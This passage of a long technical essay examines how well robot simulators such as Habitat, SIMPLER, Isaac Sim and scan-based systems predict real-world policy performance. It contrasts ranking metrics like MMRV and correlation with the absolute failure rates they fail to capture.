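| Colour | Half noise, no sliding | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

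Tuning for correlation also reduced the mean absolute error in SPL, calculated from the table, from 0.14 to 0.05. Before tuning, the simulator overestimated real SPL by 0.10 on average; afterward, it underestimated it by 0.05. MMRV, which Li and colleagues introduced years later, would have fallen from about 0.11 to 0.04. The policy that performed best in reality also scored highest in Habitat before tuning, but by a margin of only 0.01.

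The absolute scores improved because switching off sliding removed a real mistake in the physics, not because a higher correlation requires smaller errors.

SPL can also agree closely between simulation and reality while the probability of failure differs. A policy that always arrives, but by routes two thirds longer than necessary, has an SPL of 0.60, as does one that takes the shortest route but fails 40% of the time. SPL can never exceed the success rate, so the best policy, with an SPL of 0.74 on the robot, failed in at most 26% of its real runs. But SPL alone does not separate failures from detours, and the mix could differ between Habitat and the robot even where the two scores match. For success after tuning, Kadian and colleagues give only the correlation of 0.844.

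The averages also hide a problem in the hard arrangement. A supplementary table lists SPL separately for each arrangement, which gives these mean absolute errors:

| Arrangement | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.16 |

On the real robot, the hard arrangement was barely harder than the others, with an average SPL of 0.56 compared with 0.57 and 0.58. In the tuned simulator, the average for the hard arrangement was only 0.43. One policy that used estimated depth scored 0.58 in the real version of that arrangement, 0.81 in Habitat before tuning and 0.27 after it. Each policy's real score comes from only 15 runs, so chance accounts for some of the error, but the tuned simulator's scores were too low for seven of the nine policies.

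Kadian and colleagues found that simulation could not reliably predict real performance on individual routes. The low correlation is partly noise, because each route was run three times. Still, the predictions were weakest for particular situations, and anyone looking for rare failures needs to know which situations cause them.

### Choosing settings on the same nine policies

The study used all nine policies and all three arrangements both to choose the best settings and to compute the final score. That makes 0.844 and 0.875 somewhat optimistic as forecasts for a tenth policy or a different room, because the highest of 22 correlations is usually partly due to luck. With only nine policies, the estimates are also imprecise. The usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.844 a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.97, before adjusting for the choice of the best of 22. A stricter test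 would choose the settings using some of the policies and compute the correlation on the rest.

The two settings that maximised correlation don't deserve equal trust, because only one is physically realistic. Real robots don't slide around corners, so a developer could have justified switching off sliding without measuring any correlation. The other setting made the simulated robot move perfectly, although Kadian and colleagues knew that every real robot moves imprecisely. With sliding off, the correlation for SPL generally rose as the movement error shrank, so the result didn't depend on a single value. They suspected that their model of the error was too simple, or that it didn't fit their robot and floor.

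The organisers of the next contest followed the search only in part. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) announced that sliding would be off, but it also added movement error and camera noise, and it removed the sensor that had given the policy its exact position. The winning team's policy reached the goal in 28% of simulated runs, whereas earlier policies had been nearly perfect under the easier rules. Those figures mostly reflect the rules of each contest, and neither is an estimate of how often a robot would fail in someone's home.

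A tuned simulator can also become less accurate when developers use it to train new policies. Reinforcement learning will favour any behaviour that exploits the simulator's remaining errors, just as it favoured sliding. A high SRCC wouldn't reveal this because it was measured on the old policies, so developers would have to repeat some of the real runs with the new ones.

The test room was also easy to navigate. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis on robot navigation, notes that the obstacles were large boxes, the floor was smooth and even, and there were no doors or other narrow passages. Kadian and colleagues chose boxes partly because the laser scanner and the camera could both detect them easily. Tables and chairs, by contrast, have thin legs at the scanner's height.

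### The coefficient in later work

Other researchers adopted the measure, in Habitat and elsewhere. In *EmbodiedSplat*, for example, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for navigation in rooms they had scanned with an iPhone.

In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five vision networks for interpreting robots' camera images. Scores from an existing general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results on four manipulation tasks. When they built simulated versions of those tasks, with matching amounts of training data, the correlation rose to 0.895.

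Each point in that second correlation paired a network with a task. Reaching a position was easy in both simulation and reality, and pushing a cube was hard in both. This difference between tasks raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose a network. Within each task, the correlations calculated from the paper's results are lower, between 0.66 and 0.79.

The simulated and real scores also came from different policies, one set trained on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. When Silwal and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on the real robot arm, policies that had reached the target position in 80% to 97% of simulated trials never reached it. The navigation policies transferred better, but of two with 75% success in Habitat, one succeeded in 60% of its runs in a real apartment and the other in 10%. Each had only ten real runs, though a difference of five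 successes is hard to dismiss as noise.

Robohub's *visual navigation to objects in real homes* describes a test of three approaches to finding objects in six homes. The approaches ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality, but the simulated success rate for one of them was far too high. A modular system with learned parts succeeded 81% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality, a classical system 78% and 80%, and a single network trained end to end 77% and 23%.

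Papers on new simulators still present correlation as their main result. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) released more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark of eight tasks. For picking up objects, it compared simulated results with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test policies on real robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. For opening and closing drawers, cupboards and similar objects, there were fewer real trials, and the correlations were positive but less certain.

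This is good evidence that the benchmark can distinguish better picking policies from worse ones across varied scenes, rather than in one room of boxes. It provides almost no information about absolute failure rates, because the simulated and real evaluations measured different things. In simulation, a pick succeeds if the object rises at least 1 cm. The RoboArena scores give partial credit, so a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot picked up the object in 60% of trials. Kim and colleagues also took the real results from RoboArena instead of running paired trials, so even a policy with identical scores in simulation and reality might have failed for different reasons and at different rates.

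Their other experiments show how much a simulated success rate depends on the testers' choices. Some policies picked up the object and then put it down again before time ran out, so the result depended on whether the test ended at the first success. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut the success rate of π0.5, a recent VLA policy, to 2%. The older policy π0 came within 1% of π0.5 when instructions were phrased like the most common ones in the training data, but was 14% behind with other phrasings.

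## Tabletop manipulation in SIMPLER

Manipulation is harder to simulate than navigation. A navigation policy mostly has to avoid contact, but a robot arm has to grasp, push and pull objects, and a small error in friction or timing can decide whether a run succeeds. With SIMPLER, Li and colleagues applied the correlation approach from the Habitat study to manipulation.

Kadian and colleagues had trained policies in simulation and then tried them on a robot, while Li and colleagues took policies that other groups had trained on recordings of real robots and ran them in simulation. These policies could not have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as some navigation policies did by sliding along walls. But they had also never seen simulated images, and unfamiliar images can make a policy perform worse.

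Li and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to rank policies correctly, not to reproduce each policy's real behaviour exactly. An inaccurate success rate in SIMPLER doesn't contradict that aim, but it matters to anyone who uses the rate to predict how often a policy will succeed in reality.

### Matching the motion and the picture

A policy outputs commands such as "move the gripper 2 cm forward", and a controller turns them into joint movements. In simulation, each joint behaves roughly like a damped spring that pulls towards its target. Its stiffness k and damping d determine how far the arm lags or overshoots. To set them, Li and colleagues took recorded demonstrations, replayed the same commands in the simulator without any policy, and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded one:

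L(k, d) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ φₜ/2

Here T is the number of steps, xₜ and x′ₜ are the real and simulated gripper positions at step t, and φₜ is the angle between the two gripper orientations. The search for the values that minimize L took three rounds, each over a narrower range. The simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up when it used the real controller's own values, but grasped it with the fitted values.

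This search used only recorded motions, so unlike the tuning in the Habitat study, it didn't rely on the policies' own results.

For the picture, they took a frame from a video of a real trial and erased the robot and the movable objects with an image editor. They then laid the simulated robot and objects over what was left:

I = M × I_sim + (1 − M) × I_real

The mask M is 1 for pixels that show the robot or an object and 0 for the background. SIMPLER also projects the colours of real objects onto the simulated ones and recolours the robot arm. The Google robot's arm changes colour on camera as it moves, so SIMPLER averages results over four versions of the arm. The whole procedure, called Visual Matching, needs a fixed camera and doesn't reproduce shadows accurately.

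An alternative, Variant Aggregation, replaces the photographs with many rendered rooms that differ in lighting and table surface, and averages each policy's results across them.

Li and colleagues put much less effort into the physics of the objects. They took typical densities from GPT-4 or a web search and assigned friction based on material.

### The main scores

Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots: a Google robot with a camera on its head, and a small tabletop arm called the WidowX. On the Google robot they compared six policies. Three were versions of RT-1, an early Google policy, taken at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. The others were RT-1-X and RT-2-X, which were trained on data from many kinds of robot, and Octo-Base, an open-source policy.

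The table gives the Visual Matching results for each task. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | Real trials per policy | MMRV | Pearson r | Mean absolute error | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 75 | 0.031 | 0.976 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Move one object near another | 60 | 0.111 | 0.855 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Open or close a drawer | 54 | 0.055 | 0.915 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
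| Open a drawer and put an apple in it | 27 | 0.000 | 0.969 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The headline averages over the first three tasks are an MMRV of 0.056 and an r of 0.924. The summary table behind these averages lists 0.027 and 0.942 for the drawers, but the detailed results give 0.055 and 0.915, which agree with the success rates. Using the detailed figures changes the averages to 0.066 and 0.915, which is too small a difference to affect the conclusion.

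These are good scores for choosing a policy. A common shortcut, which requires no simulator, is to check how closely a policy's outputs match recorded demonstrations. On the same tasks, this method had an average MMRV of 0.375 and an r of 0.308. Variant Aggregation was in between, at 0.143 and 0.778.

In the can task, the simulator ranked the three best policies in reverse order. On the robot, RT-1 at 15% of its training succeeded 69 times out of 75, RT-2-X 68 times and the fully trained RT-1 64 times. Their simulated success rates were 71%, 79% and 86%. MMRV stays low because the real gaps are small. This is reasonable, since a difference of five successes in 75 trials could easily be chance.

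The simulated failure rates of those policies did not always match the real ones. The fully trained RT-1 failed in 15% of real trials and 14% of simulated ones, but RT-1 at 15% of its training failed in 8% of real trials and 29% of simulated ones. Someone who had checked only the fully trained version would have trusted the simulator far too much.

The high r in this task also depends on the two weak policies, Octo-Base and the barely trained RT-1. Among the four policies that succeed in at least three quarters of real trials, r is only about 0.62.

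Li and colleagues compared three policies on four WidowX tasks. On one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, r was 1.000. Octo-Small succeeded in 12.5% of real trials and 4% of simulated ones, and the other two policies never succeeded in either setting. With those two tied at zero, r would have been 1 whatever Octo-Small's success rates were, as long as both were above zero.

The simulator overestimated failure rates on the Google robot but underestimated them when the WidowX had to put an eggplant in a basket. On the eggplant task, Octo-Base failed in 77% of real trials and 57% of simulated ones, and Octo-Small in 57% and 43%. The simulator still ranked the policies correctly, with an MMRV of 0 and an r of 0.990. A correction learned on the Google robot would have made the errors in the failure rates worse.

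### The same task in a second simulator

SIMPLER runs on the SAPIEN physics simulator. To see whether their results depended on it, Li and colleagues rebuilt two of the tasks in Nvidia's Isaac Sim, using varied rooms instead of photographs. The table shows the results for five policies picking up a can. The last column gives their failures in SAPIEN, also with varied rooms.

| Policy | Real success | Isaac Sim success | Real failures | Isaac Sim failures | SAPIEN failures |
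|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 0.920 | 0.441 | 8.0% | 55.9% | 18.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 0.853 | 0.410 | 14.7% | 59.0% | 10.2% |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.380 | 24.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.015 | 70.7% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| RT-1, start of training | 0.133 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

Isaac Sim makes only one mistake in the order. Octo-Base beats the barely trained RT-1 on the robot but loses to it in simulation. The real gap between them is 0.293 − 0.133 = 0.160, so each contributes 0.160 and the other three policies contribute nothing:

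MMRV = (0.160 + 0.160 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.064

Li and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.973 (the rounded rates in the table give 0.976). By either figure, Isaac Sim is a good guide to which policy is better.

Isaac Sim is a very poor guide to how often a policy fails in reality. The best policy fails in 8% of real trials and 56% of simulated ones. The 8% comes from six failures in 75 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, still far below 56%. Dividing the simulated failure rates by a constant wouldn't help, because the simulated rate is seven times the real one for the best policy and 1.1 times for the worst.

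Failure rates also differ between the two simulators. The fully trained RT-1 fails in 10% of runs in SAPIEN and 59% in Isaac Sim. On these five policies, Isaac Sim has the better MMRV (0.064 versus 0.091) but about twice the mean absolute error (0.33 versus 0.16). Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of physics simulator is not critical for the tasks they tested. That holds for ranking, but a developer who wanted a failure rate would get very different estimates from the two simulators.

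### Changing the scene without changing the score

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered by running three policies on the drawer tasks with different combinations of background, drawer texture and arm texture. Here are three of the results for opening a drawer, with the mean absolute error calculated from the success rates.

| Scene | RT-1, fully trained | RT-1, 15% of training | RT-1-X | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
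|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.815 | 0.704 | 0.519 | – | – |
| Photographed background, matched drawer and arm | 0.703 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Rendered room, original drawer and arm | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Rendered room, matched drawer and arm | 0.407 | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.42 |

All three simulated scenes put the policies in the same order as the real robot does. In the rendered room with the original textures, RT-1-X fails in 93% of runs, compared with 48% on the robot. Matching the drawer and the arm to reality in that room increased the average error. Li and colleagues suspect that policies do worse when parts of a scene don't match visually.

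Combining opening and closing shows the same pattern. Five of the seven scenes tested have the same MMRV, 0.087, although their average gap between real and simulated success ranges from 0.198 to 0.328. The MMRV is the same because all five scenes share one serious ranking mistake. RT-1-X is the worst of the three policies at closing a drawer on the real robot, but it ranks first in each of these scenes. That mistake determines the MMRV even when the simulated success rates change. The complete method had the lowest MMRV, 0.050, and the smallest gap, 0.136, so the work on the simulated images improved the match in success rates as well as in ranking.

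MMRV and r were also insensitive to physics in the can task. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2. In all 16 combinations, MMRV was 0.031, and r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. Across these tests and a similar one on drawer friction, success rates changed by up to 15%.

They take this as evidence that SIMPLER tolerates rough guesses about physical properties. That is true for ranking, and it means users don't have to weigh the can. But a change of that size could more than double the failure rate of a policy that fails one time in ten. A forecast of that policy's failures would depend on a friction value roughly estimated from the type of material.

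Varying a simulator's parameters also can't reveal a mechanism that the simulator lacks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens a drawer easily in simulation, while the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch. Adjusting the simulated joint friction could not have reproduced the catch.

Errors in the arm's own motion did make the ranking less accurate. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fitted controller. As its tracking error L rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and then 0.432, MMRV for the can task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and then 0.100.

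Adding a policy can improve a simulation's ranking score while making its predicted success rates less accurate. Li and colleagues trained another version of RT-1 on can-picking alone, and it succeeded in 68% of real trials and 40% of simulated ones. Including it reduced the ranking error, MMRV, from 0.031 to 0.027, because the simulation ranked the new policy correctly and the error was now averaged over seven policies instead of six. The mean absolute error in success rates rose from 0.13 to 0.15.

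### A test of absolute agreement

Li and colleagues knew that their main scores say nothing about absolute rates, and in an appendix they added a check that does. For each policy they compared the list of real outcomes with the list of simulated outcomes using a Kruskal-Wallis test. The test ranks all the outcomes together and asks whether one group sits higher than chance would explain. When every outcome is a 0 or a 1, it is almost identical to the familiar chi-squared test for a difference between two success rates:

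H = χ² × (n − 1)/n

where n is the total number of runs. They then counted the policies with a significant difference, meaning p < 0.05.

With Visual Matching, the test found a significant difference between simulation and reality for three of the six policies at picking up a can, three at moving objects together, two at the drawer tasks and none at the apple task. On the WidowX, there was none for completing any of the four tasks. In total, eight of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that the simulator often matches reality in absolute terms too, and they say the test and MMRV cover each other's weaknesses.

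Adding the test was a good idea, but with few trials, a non-significant result is weak evidence of agreement. Octo-Base put a spoon on a towel in 33% of real trials and 12.5% of simulated ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Nor was the difference for RT-1-X in the apple task, where it succeeded in 41% of real trials and 21% of simulated ones. The 95% confidence interval for RT-1-X's gap runs from about −1 to 40 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both near-perfect agreement and a very large error. To show agreement, a tester would have to pick an acceptable gap in advance and run enough trials for the whole interval to fall inside it.

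The SIMPLER paper applies the test only to the Visual Matching results. In the Isaac Sim can task, the test would have flagged at least four of the five policies, even with only 75 simulated runs per policy.

### The policy that operators stopped

The 0.000 that Li and colleagues list for the barely trained RT-1 in the drawer results is not really a success rate. The operators ended the test after two real trials because they decided that the policy might damage the robot, as a footnote explains.

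Two trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if both failed, the true rate could be as high as 78%, since a policy with that rate would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The zero is a sensible guess for a policy with almost no training, and it hardly affects the ranking scores. Without this policy, r for the drawers would be 0.927 instead of 0.915. But including it shrinks the average bias from −0.15 to −0.10, because it is the only policy with a simulated drawer rate above its real one.

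More seriously, the table omits the reason for stopping, so a policy that might break the robot looks the same as one that never touches the drawer. In simulation, the only policy that the operators considered dangerous completed all its runs and closed the drawer in 28% of them. SIMPLER's results record whether the robot completed the task and, for some tasks, whether it grasped the object, but not how hard it pushed, so they give no sign of the danger.

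Stopping was the right decision, but it leaves the least real data on the policies most likely to do damage. Simulation could supply the missing data without risking a real robot, but only if the simulator models forces well enough and the testers record them.

### Predicting what will upset a policy

Besides comparing average success rates, Li and colleagues tested whether SIMPLER could predict how a perturbation would affect a policy. They took a version of RT-1 trained without image augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures) and changed five things about the scene. The table shows the average size of the resulting change in success rate. The real-world figures come from an earlier tabletop study.

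| Perturbation | Change in simulation | Change in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Lighting | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Extra objects | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Table texture | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Camera position | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The five changes rank in the same order in simulation and reality, so MMRV is 0, and four of the five effect sizes are also close. The exception is a new table texture, which was nearly three times as harmful in reality as in simulation. It was less than a third as harmful as moving the camera in simulation, but nearly as harmful in reality. The effect sizes matched much better for a version of RT-1 trained with augmentation, with 0.19 in simulation and 0.17 in reality for the table texture.

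While tuning the arm's colours in simulation, Li and colleagues noticed that Octo-Base was very sensitive to them. Its simulated success rate at picking up a can ranged from 0% to 29% depending on the colour, while RT-1-X's stayed between 51% and 65%. When they then wrapped the real robot's arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%.

The simulator gave testers a specific hazard to try on the robot, an unfamiliar-looking arm, before anyone had tested it there, and it did make a real policy fail completely. The simulator did not predict the size of the effect on RT-1-X well, since the real drop was larger than the whole simulated range. It also could not be used to estimate how often a robot will meet such an arm.

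### Newer policies in the same kind of scene

SIMPLER is still widely used. Its code release, *SimplerEnv*, includes the real and simulated success rates so that others can compare their methods. RoboVerse, a simulation platform that has rebuilt all 25 SIMPLER tasks, calls SIMPLER the standard suite for testing real-world policies in simulation. The November 2026 survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* still cites SIMPLER's strong correlation with real-world results, but adds that agreement depends on how the evaluation is set up.

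One reason for that caution is a test of newer policies by Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*. Their system runs real robot trials around the clock, resetting the scene and scoring each trial automatically, so they had an interest in showing that simulation falls short. But they compared SIMPLER with trials that people ran and judged by hand, and they published every count. They ran six policies 50 times per task in a sink scene much like SIMPLER's and in a drawer scene that they built and added to SIMPLER. The scores below are calculated from their counts.

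| Task | MMRV | Pearson r | Mean absolute error | Largest error for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.153 | 0.94 | 0.09 | Open-π0: 48% real, 68% simulated |
| Close a drawer | 0.457 | 0.27 | 0.40 | OpenVLA: 92% real, 4% simulated |
| Move an eggplant to a basket | 0.217 | 0.13 | 0.26 | Open-π0: 14% real, 90% simulated |
| Move an eggplant to a sink | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Open-π0: 94% real, 12% simulated |

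On two of the four tasks, SIMPLER did not even rank the policies correctly. A developer using it to choose a policy for the basket task would have picked Open-π0, an open reproduction of π0, which failed in 86% of real trials. MiniVLA failed in only 24% of real trials, but it did far worse than Open-π0 in simulation, where it failed 80% of the time.

In the original study, the basket task had an r of 0.990. The two studies used different scenes, and Octo-Small, which appears in both, went from 43% to 0% on the real robot, so some of the decline may come from a different sink or camera. But the original figure also came from only three policies, two of them versions of Octo. A correlation measured on a few related policies is weak evidence that the simulator can be trusted with a new one. Zhou and colleagues found that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affected some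 policies much more than others.

Open-π0 was the only policy that moved the eggplant to the sink on the real robot, and it also had the highest success rate in simulation, so MMRV for that task is 0. Someone relying on the simulator would have chosen the right policy but expected it to fail 44 times in 50, whereas it failed three times on the real robot.

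## Scenes rebuilt from camera scans

SIMPLER draws its robot over a photograph, so its camera has to stay still. Many recent policies also use cameras on the robot's wrists, and a single photograph can't show what a moving camera would see. Newer simulators therefore rebuild the scene in 3D from a video scan.

### From a video to a simulator

The main example is YUBI-Real2Sim, which Nishizawa and colleagues built for two-armed robots with a fisheye camera on each wrist. To copy a room, they film it for about four minutes with a 200-degree camera. Software keeps the sharpest 150 to 219 frames and cuts each into nine ordinary pictures facing different ways. A second program compares the pictures to work out where the camera was for each one.

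The next step is Gaussian splatting, which fills a virtual space with millions of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, a shape, a colour c and an opacity α. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a line of sight through the blobs, from nearest to farthest, and blends their colours:

C = Σₖ cₖ αₖ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. Training adjusts the blobs until the rendered images Î match the photographs I, mainly by minimizing Σᵢ ‖Îᵢ − Iᵢ‖². The model can then show the room from new camera positions. But where few photographs cover a surface, they constrain the blobs poorly, and the model can have holes, bent surfaces or floating specks.

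The blobs have no mass and can't collide with anything, so any object the robot touches needs a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Nishizawa and colleagues use a generative model to produce meshes of the cup, tape and pen, and a language model to guess their mass and friction. The physics engine MuJoCo calculates how the robot and the objects move. The renderer draws the background and the meshes separately, keeps whichever is nearer the camera at each pixel, and warps the result into a fisheye image for the policy.

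Errors in the picture and errors in the physics can therefore arise independently, and they may push the success rate in opposite directions.

### Eight of nine pairs

Nishizawa and colleagues tested policies in three scenes. Duo and Flat both use a pair of Franka arms but differ in table and background. The third scene uses another two-armed robot, the TX-G2. In each scene, the robot had to move a cup, put a roll of tape in a box and put a pen in a box. Every task had two candidate policies based on π0.5, which gives nine pairs to rank across the three scenes. They ran 20 real and 80 simulated trials of each policy per scene.

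Despite its average error of 31.4 percentage points, the simulator misranked only one of the nine pairs, the cup task in the Flat scene:

| | Real trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Policy 2 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 59 of 80 (73.75%) |

In the real trials, policy 1 beat policy 2 by a single success. With one more success, policy 2 would have tied, the pair would have been dropped from the score, and the simulator would have ranked all eight remaining pairs correctly. With two more, policy 2 would have come out ahead, as it did in the simulator, and all nine pairs would have been ranked correctly. The 95% interval for the real gap runs from about 25 points in favour of policy 2 to 35 points in favour of policy 1, so we can't tell from these trials which policy is better.

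Chance is less likely to explain the error in policy 2's success rate than the apparent ranking mistake. A policy with a true success rate of 73.75% would succeed seven or fewer times in 20 trials only about once in 3,000 such tests. So the simulator may have ranked the policies correctly, but it almost certainly made policy 2 look far more reliable than it is. Its success rate for policy 1 was nearly right.

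Luck can also raise the score. One of the eight correct pairs was the tape task on the TX-G2, where the simulated results were 15 successes against 14 in 80 trials each. That pair counts as much as the pen task in the Duo scene, with simulated results of 25 against 1.

### A grasp that cannot slip

MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so an object held in a simulated gripper can gradually creep out of it. To prevent this, Nishizawa and colleagues made the simulator attach an object to the gripper as soon as the inner surfaces of both fingers touch it. They acknowledge that this ignores how firm the grip is and suppresses failures caused by slipping.

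The rule removes some false failures, since a real gripper might have held an object that crept out of the simulated one, but it also removes slips that would happen in reality. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of real trials because it misses the object and in another 3% because the object slips. Even if a simulator with this rule reproduced the misses perfectly, it would give a failure rate of 5% instead of 8%, however many trials the testers ran.

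The failures that simulation misses may also cause more damage, since a cup that slips out of the gripper halfway to the shelf falls. The ranking still holds if both policies drop objects about equally often, but it may not if one pinches a cup by its rim and the other holds it firmly, because both get the same credit in simulation.

This could partly explain why policy 2 did so well in the simulated cup task. Nishizawa and colleagues didn't test that, and finding out would require videos of the real failures.

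### Damaged backgrounds

The blobs in the background never touch the robot, so damaging them changes only what the policy sees. Nishizawa and colleagues used this to test how good a scan has to be. They cut holes in the ceiling, scattered floating specks above the table, or added false bumps 10 to 30 mm high to the tabletop. They kept the physics, objects and random seeds fixed. They also rebuilt each scene from fewer pictures.

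The table shows how many of the nine rankings still agreed with reality. It also shows how many pairs had significantly different simulated success rates with the original background (p < 0.05 in Fisher's exact test) but not with the altered one.

| Background | Rankings that match reality | Pairs that lost separation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 9 | – |
| Narrower ceiling hole | 7 of 9 | 1 |
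| Wider ceiling hole | 7 of 9 | 4 |
| Floating specks, at each of three heights | 7 of 9 | 1 |
| Bumpy tabletop | 8 of 9 | 2 |
| Only the central picture from each frame | 8 of 9 | 5 |
| Central pictures, one continuous 30% removed | 7 of 9 | 3 |
| Central pictures, a random 30% removed | 6 of 9 | 3 |

The ranking score looks fairly robust, but it hides large changes in the success rates. With the wider ceiling hole, the better pen policy in the Duo scene fell from 25 successes to 7, and the other rose from 1 to 4. The order was unchanged, so the pair still counted as correct. Yet the better policy's simulated failure rate had risen from 69% to 91% because of missing ceiling, which has nothing to do with picking up a pen. (A fisheye camera on a wrist sees a lot of ceiling.)

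The holes and specks reversed only one ranking, the one for the tape task on the TX-G2. Most of these reversals mean little, because the original result was 15 successes against 14. The narrower hole, however, clearly hurt the first policy more than the second. It cut the first from 15 successes to 1 and the second from 14 to 9, a significant difference in the wrong direction.

Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether five measures of image quality could identify a bad scan without testing on the real robot. Three were standard scores that compare a rendered image with a real photograph taken from the same position. The other two came from NVS-SQA, a neural network that scores rendered images without a reference photograph. One used images rendered from those same positions, and the other used the robot's own views. For each task, they chose a quality threshold using two of the scenes, then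 used it to predict which simulated rankings in the third scene would differ from the real ones.

None of the five did better than trusting every scene, which would have been right in 35 of 45 cases, while the best of them was right in 32. Only ten rankings were wrong, and five of those were for the Flat cup task, whose real ranking depends on one success. All three wrong tape rankings came from the TX-G2 scene, so when it was the test scene, the other two scenes had no wrong tape rankings to learn from.

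NVS-SQA appeared to do better, correctly predicting in 13 of 15 cases whether all three rankings in a scene would hold. But with only three rooms, it's hard to tell whether it measured reliability or just differences between the rooms. All five Duo backgrounds were reliable and nine of the ten others were not, so a score that only separated Duo from the other two rooms would be right in 14 of 15 cases. NVS-SQA also varied much more between rooms than between good and bad scans of one room.

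### Policies that do worse on simulated images

Three similar systems give a better idea of whether simulated success rates tend to be too high or too low. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) scanned a workspace mainly to generate training data, but first checked whether policies performed similarly in the simulated copy and the real workspace. They trained three kinds of policy on 100 human demonstrations per task. One task was to put a block in a bowl, and the other was to put a banana and a peach on a plate.

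MMRV was 0 on both tasks, and r was 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success for five of the six combinations of policy and task, and equal to it for the sixth. With 15 trials per policy, 7 points is one trial and 14 is about two, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. But all five are in the same direction, and Sato and colleagues describe the simulator as pessimistic. They also included a policy trained from scratch to get a wider range of performance, which makes a correct ranking easier.

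Tests with PolaRiS, another scanning system, suggest that the pessimism comes more from the simulated images than from the simulated motion. An early version of the paper, *PolaRiS* (2025), describes two experiments that mix a real robot with a simulated one. In the first, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its commands and the simulated arm copied the real arm's motion. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. In the second, the policy received real images while the real arm followed the simulated arm's motion, and performance didn't fall.

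This is good evidence that the simulated images made the policy perform worse, since it had learned from real ones. It is weaker evidence that the physics was accurate. In the second experiment, the real gripper held real objects, so the test covered the arm's motion but not simulated friction or grasping.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in *POLARIS*, the later conference version, by giving each policy a little practice with simulated images. They trained five policies for 1,000 more steps on a mix of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The roughly 350 simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, so they didn't teach the test tasks. After this training, the average r across six test scenes was 0.83. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

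Retraining the policies seems reasonable for ranking them, but it creates a new problem for predicting failures, because the real trials used the original policies and the simulated trials used the retrained versions. Jain and colleagues define their method to allow this difference, as long as every real policy has a fixed simulated counterpart.

Their scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates either. Moving a cup onto a cutting board, for example, has three steps, so a policy that always reaches and lifts the cup but never puts it on the board scores 0.67 even though it fails every time.

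Jain and colleagues write that precise modelling of absolute performance is outside the scope of their work and has much room for improvement. When they varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's controller settings by up to 10%, every policy's score fell, but the policies' relative performance held up and r stayed at 0.76 or above.

### Success rates in SimFoundry

*SimFoundry* gives the most complete record of absolute rates, with real and simulated results for every policy. The system builds a scene from one video, and the policies tested in it had no training on simulated images. The paper counts only complete successes, on the grounds that partial credit is easier to match. The mean r was 0.911 and the mean MMRV was 0.018.

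The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published success rates. The first three tasks have three policies each, fine-tuned on real demonstrations of the task. The other four have five general policies each, with no fine-tuning.

| Task | Pearson r | MMRV | Mean absolute error | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a plate, bowl and cup | 0.883 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 0.915 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.39 |
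| Throw a cup in a bin | 0.910 | 0.067 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 0.907 | 0.016 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Clear a table | 0.810 | 0.016 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| Put fruit on a plate | 0.960 | 0.016 | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

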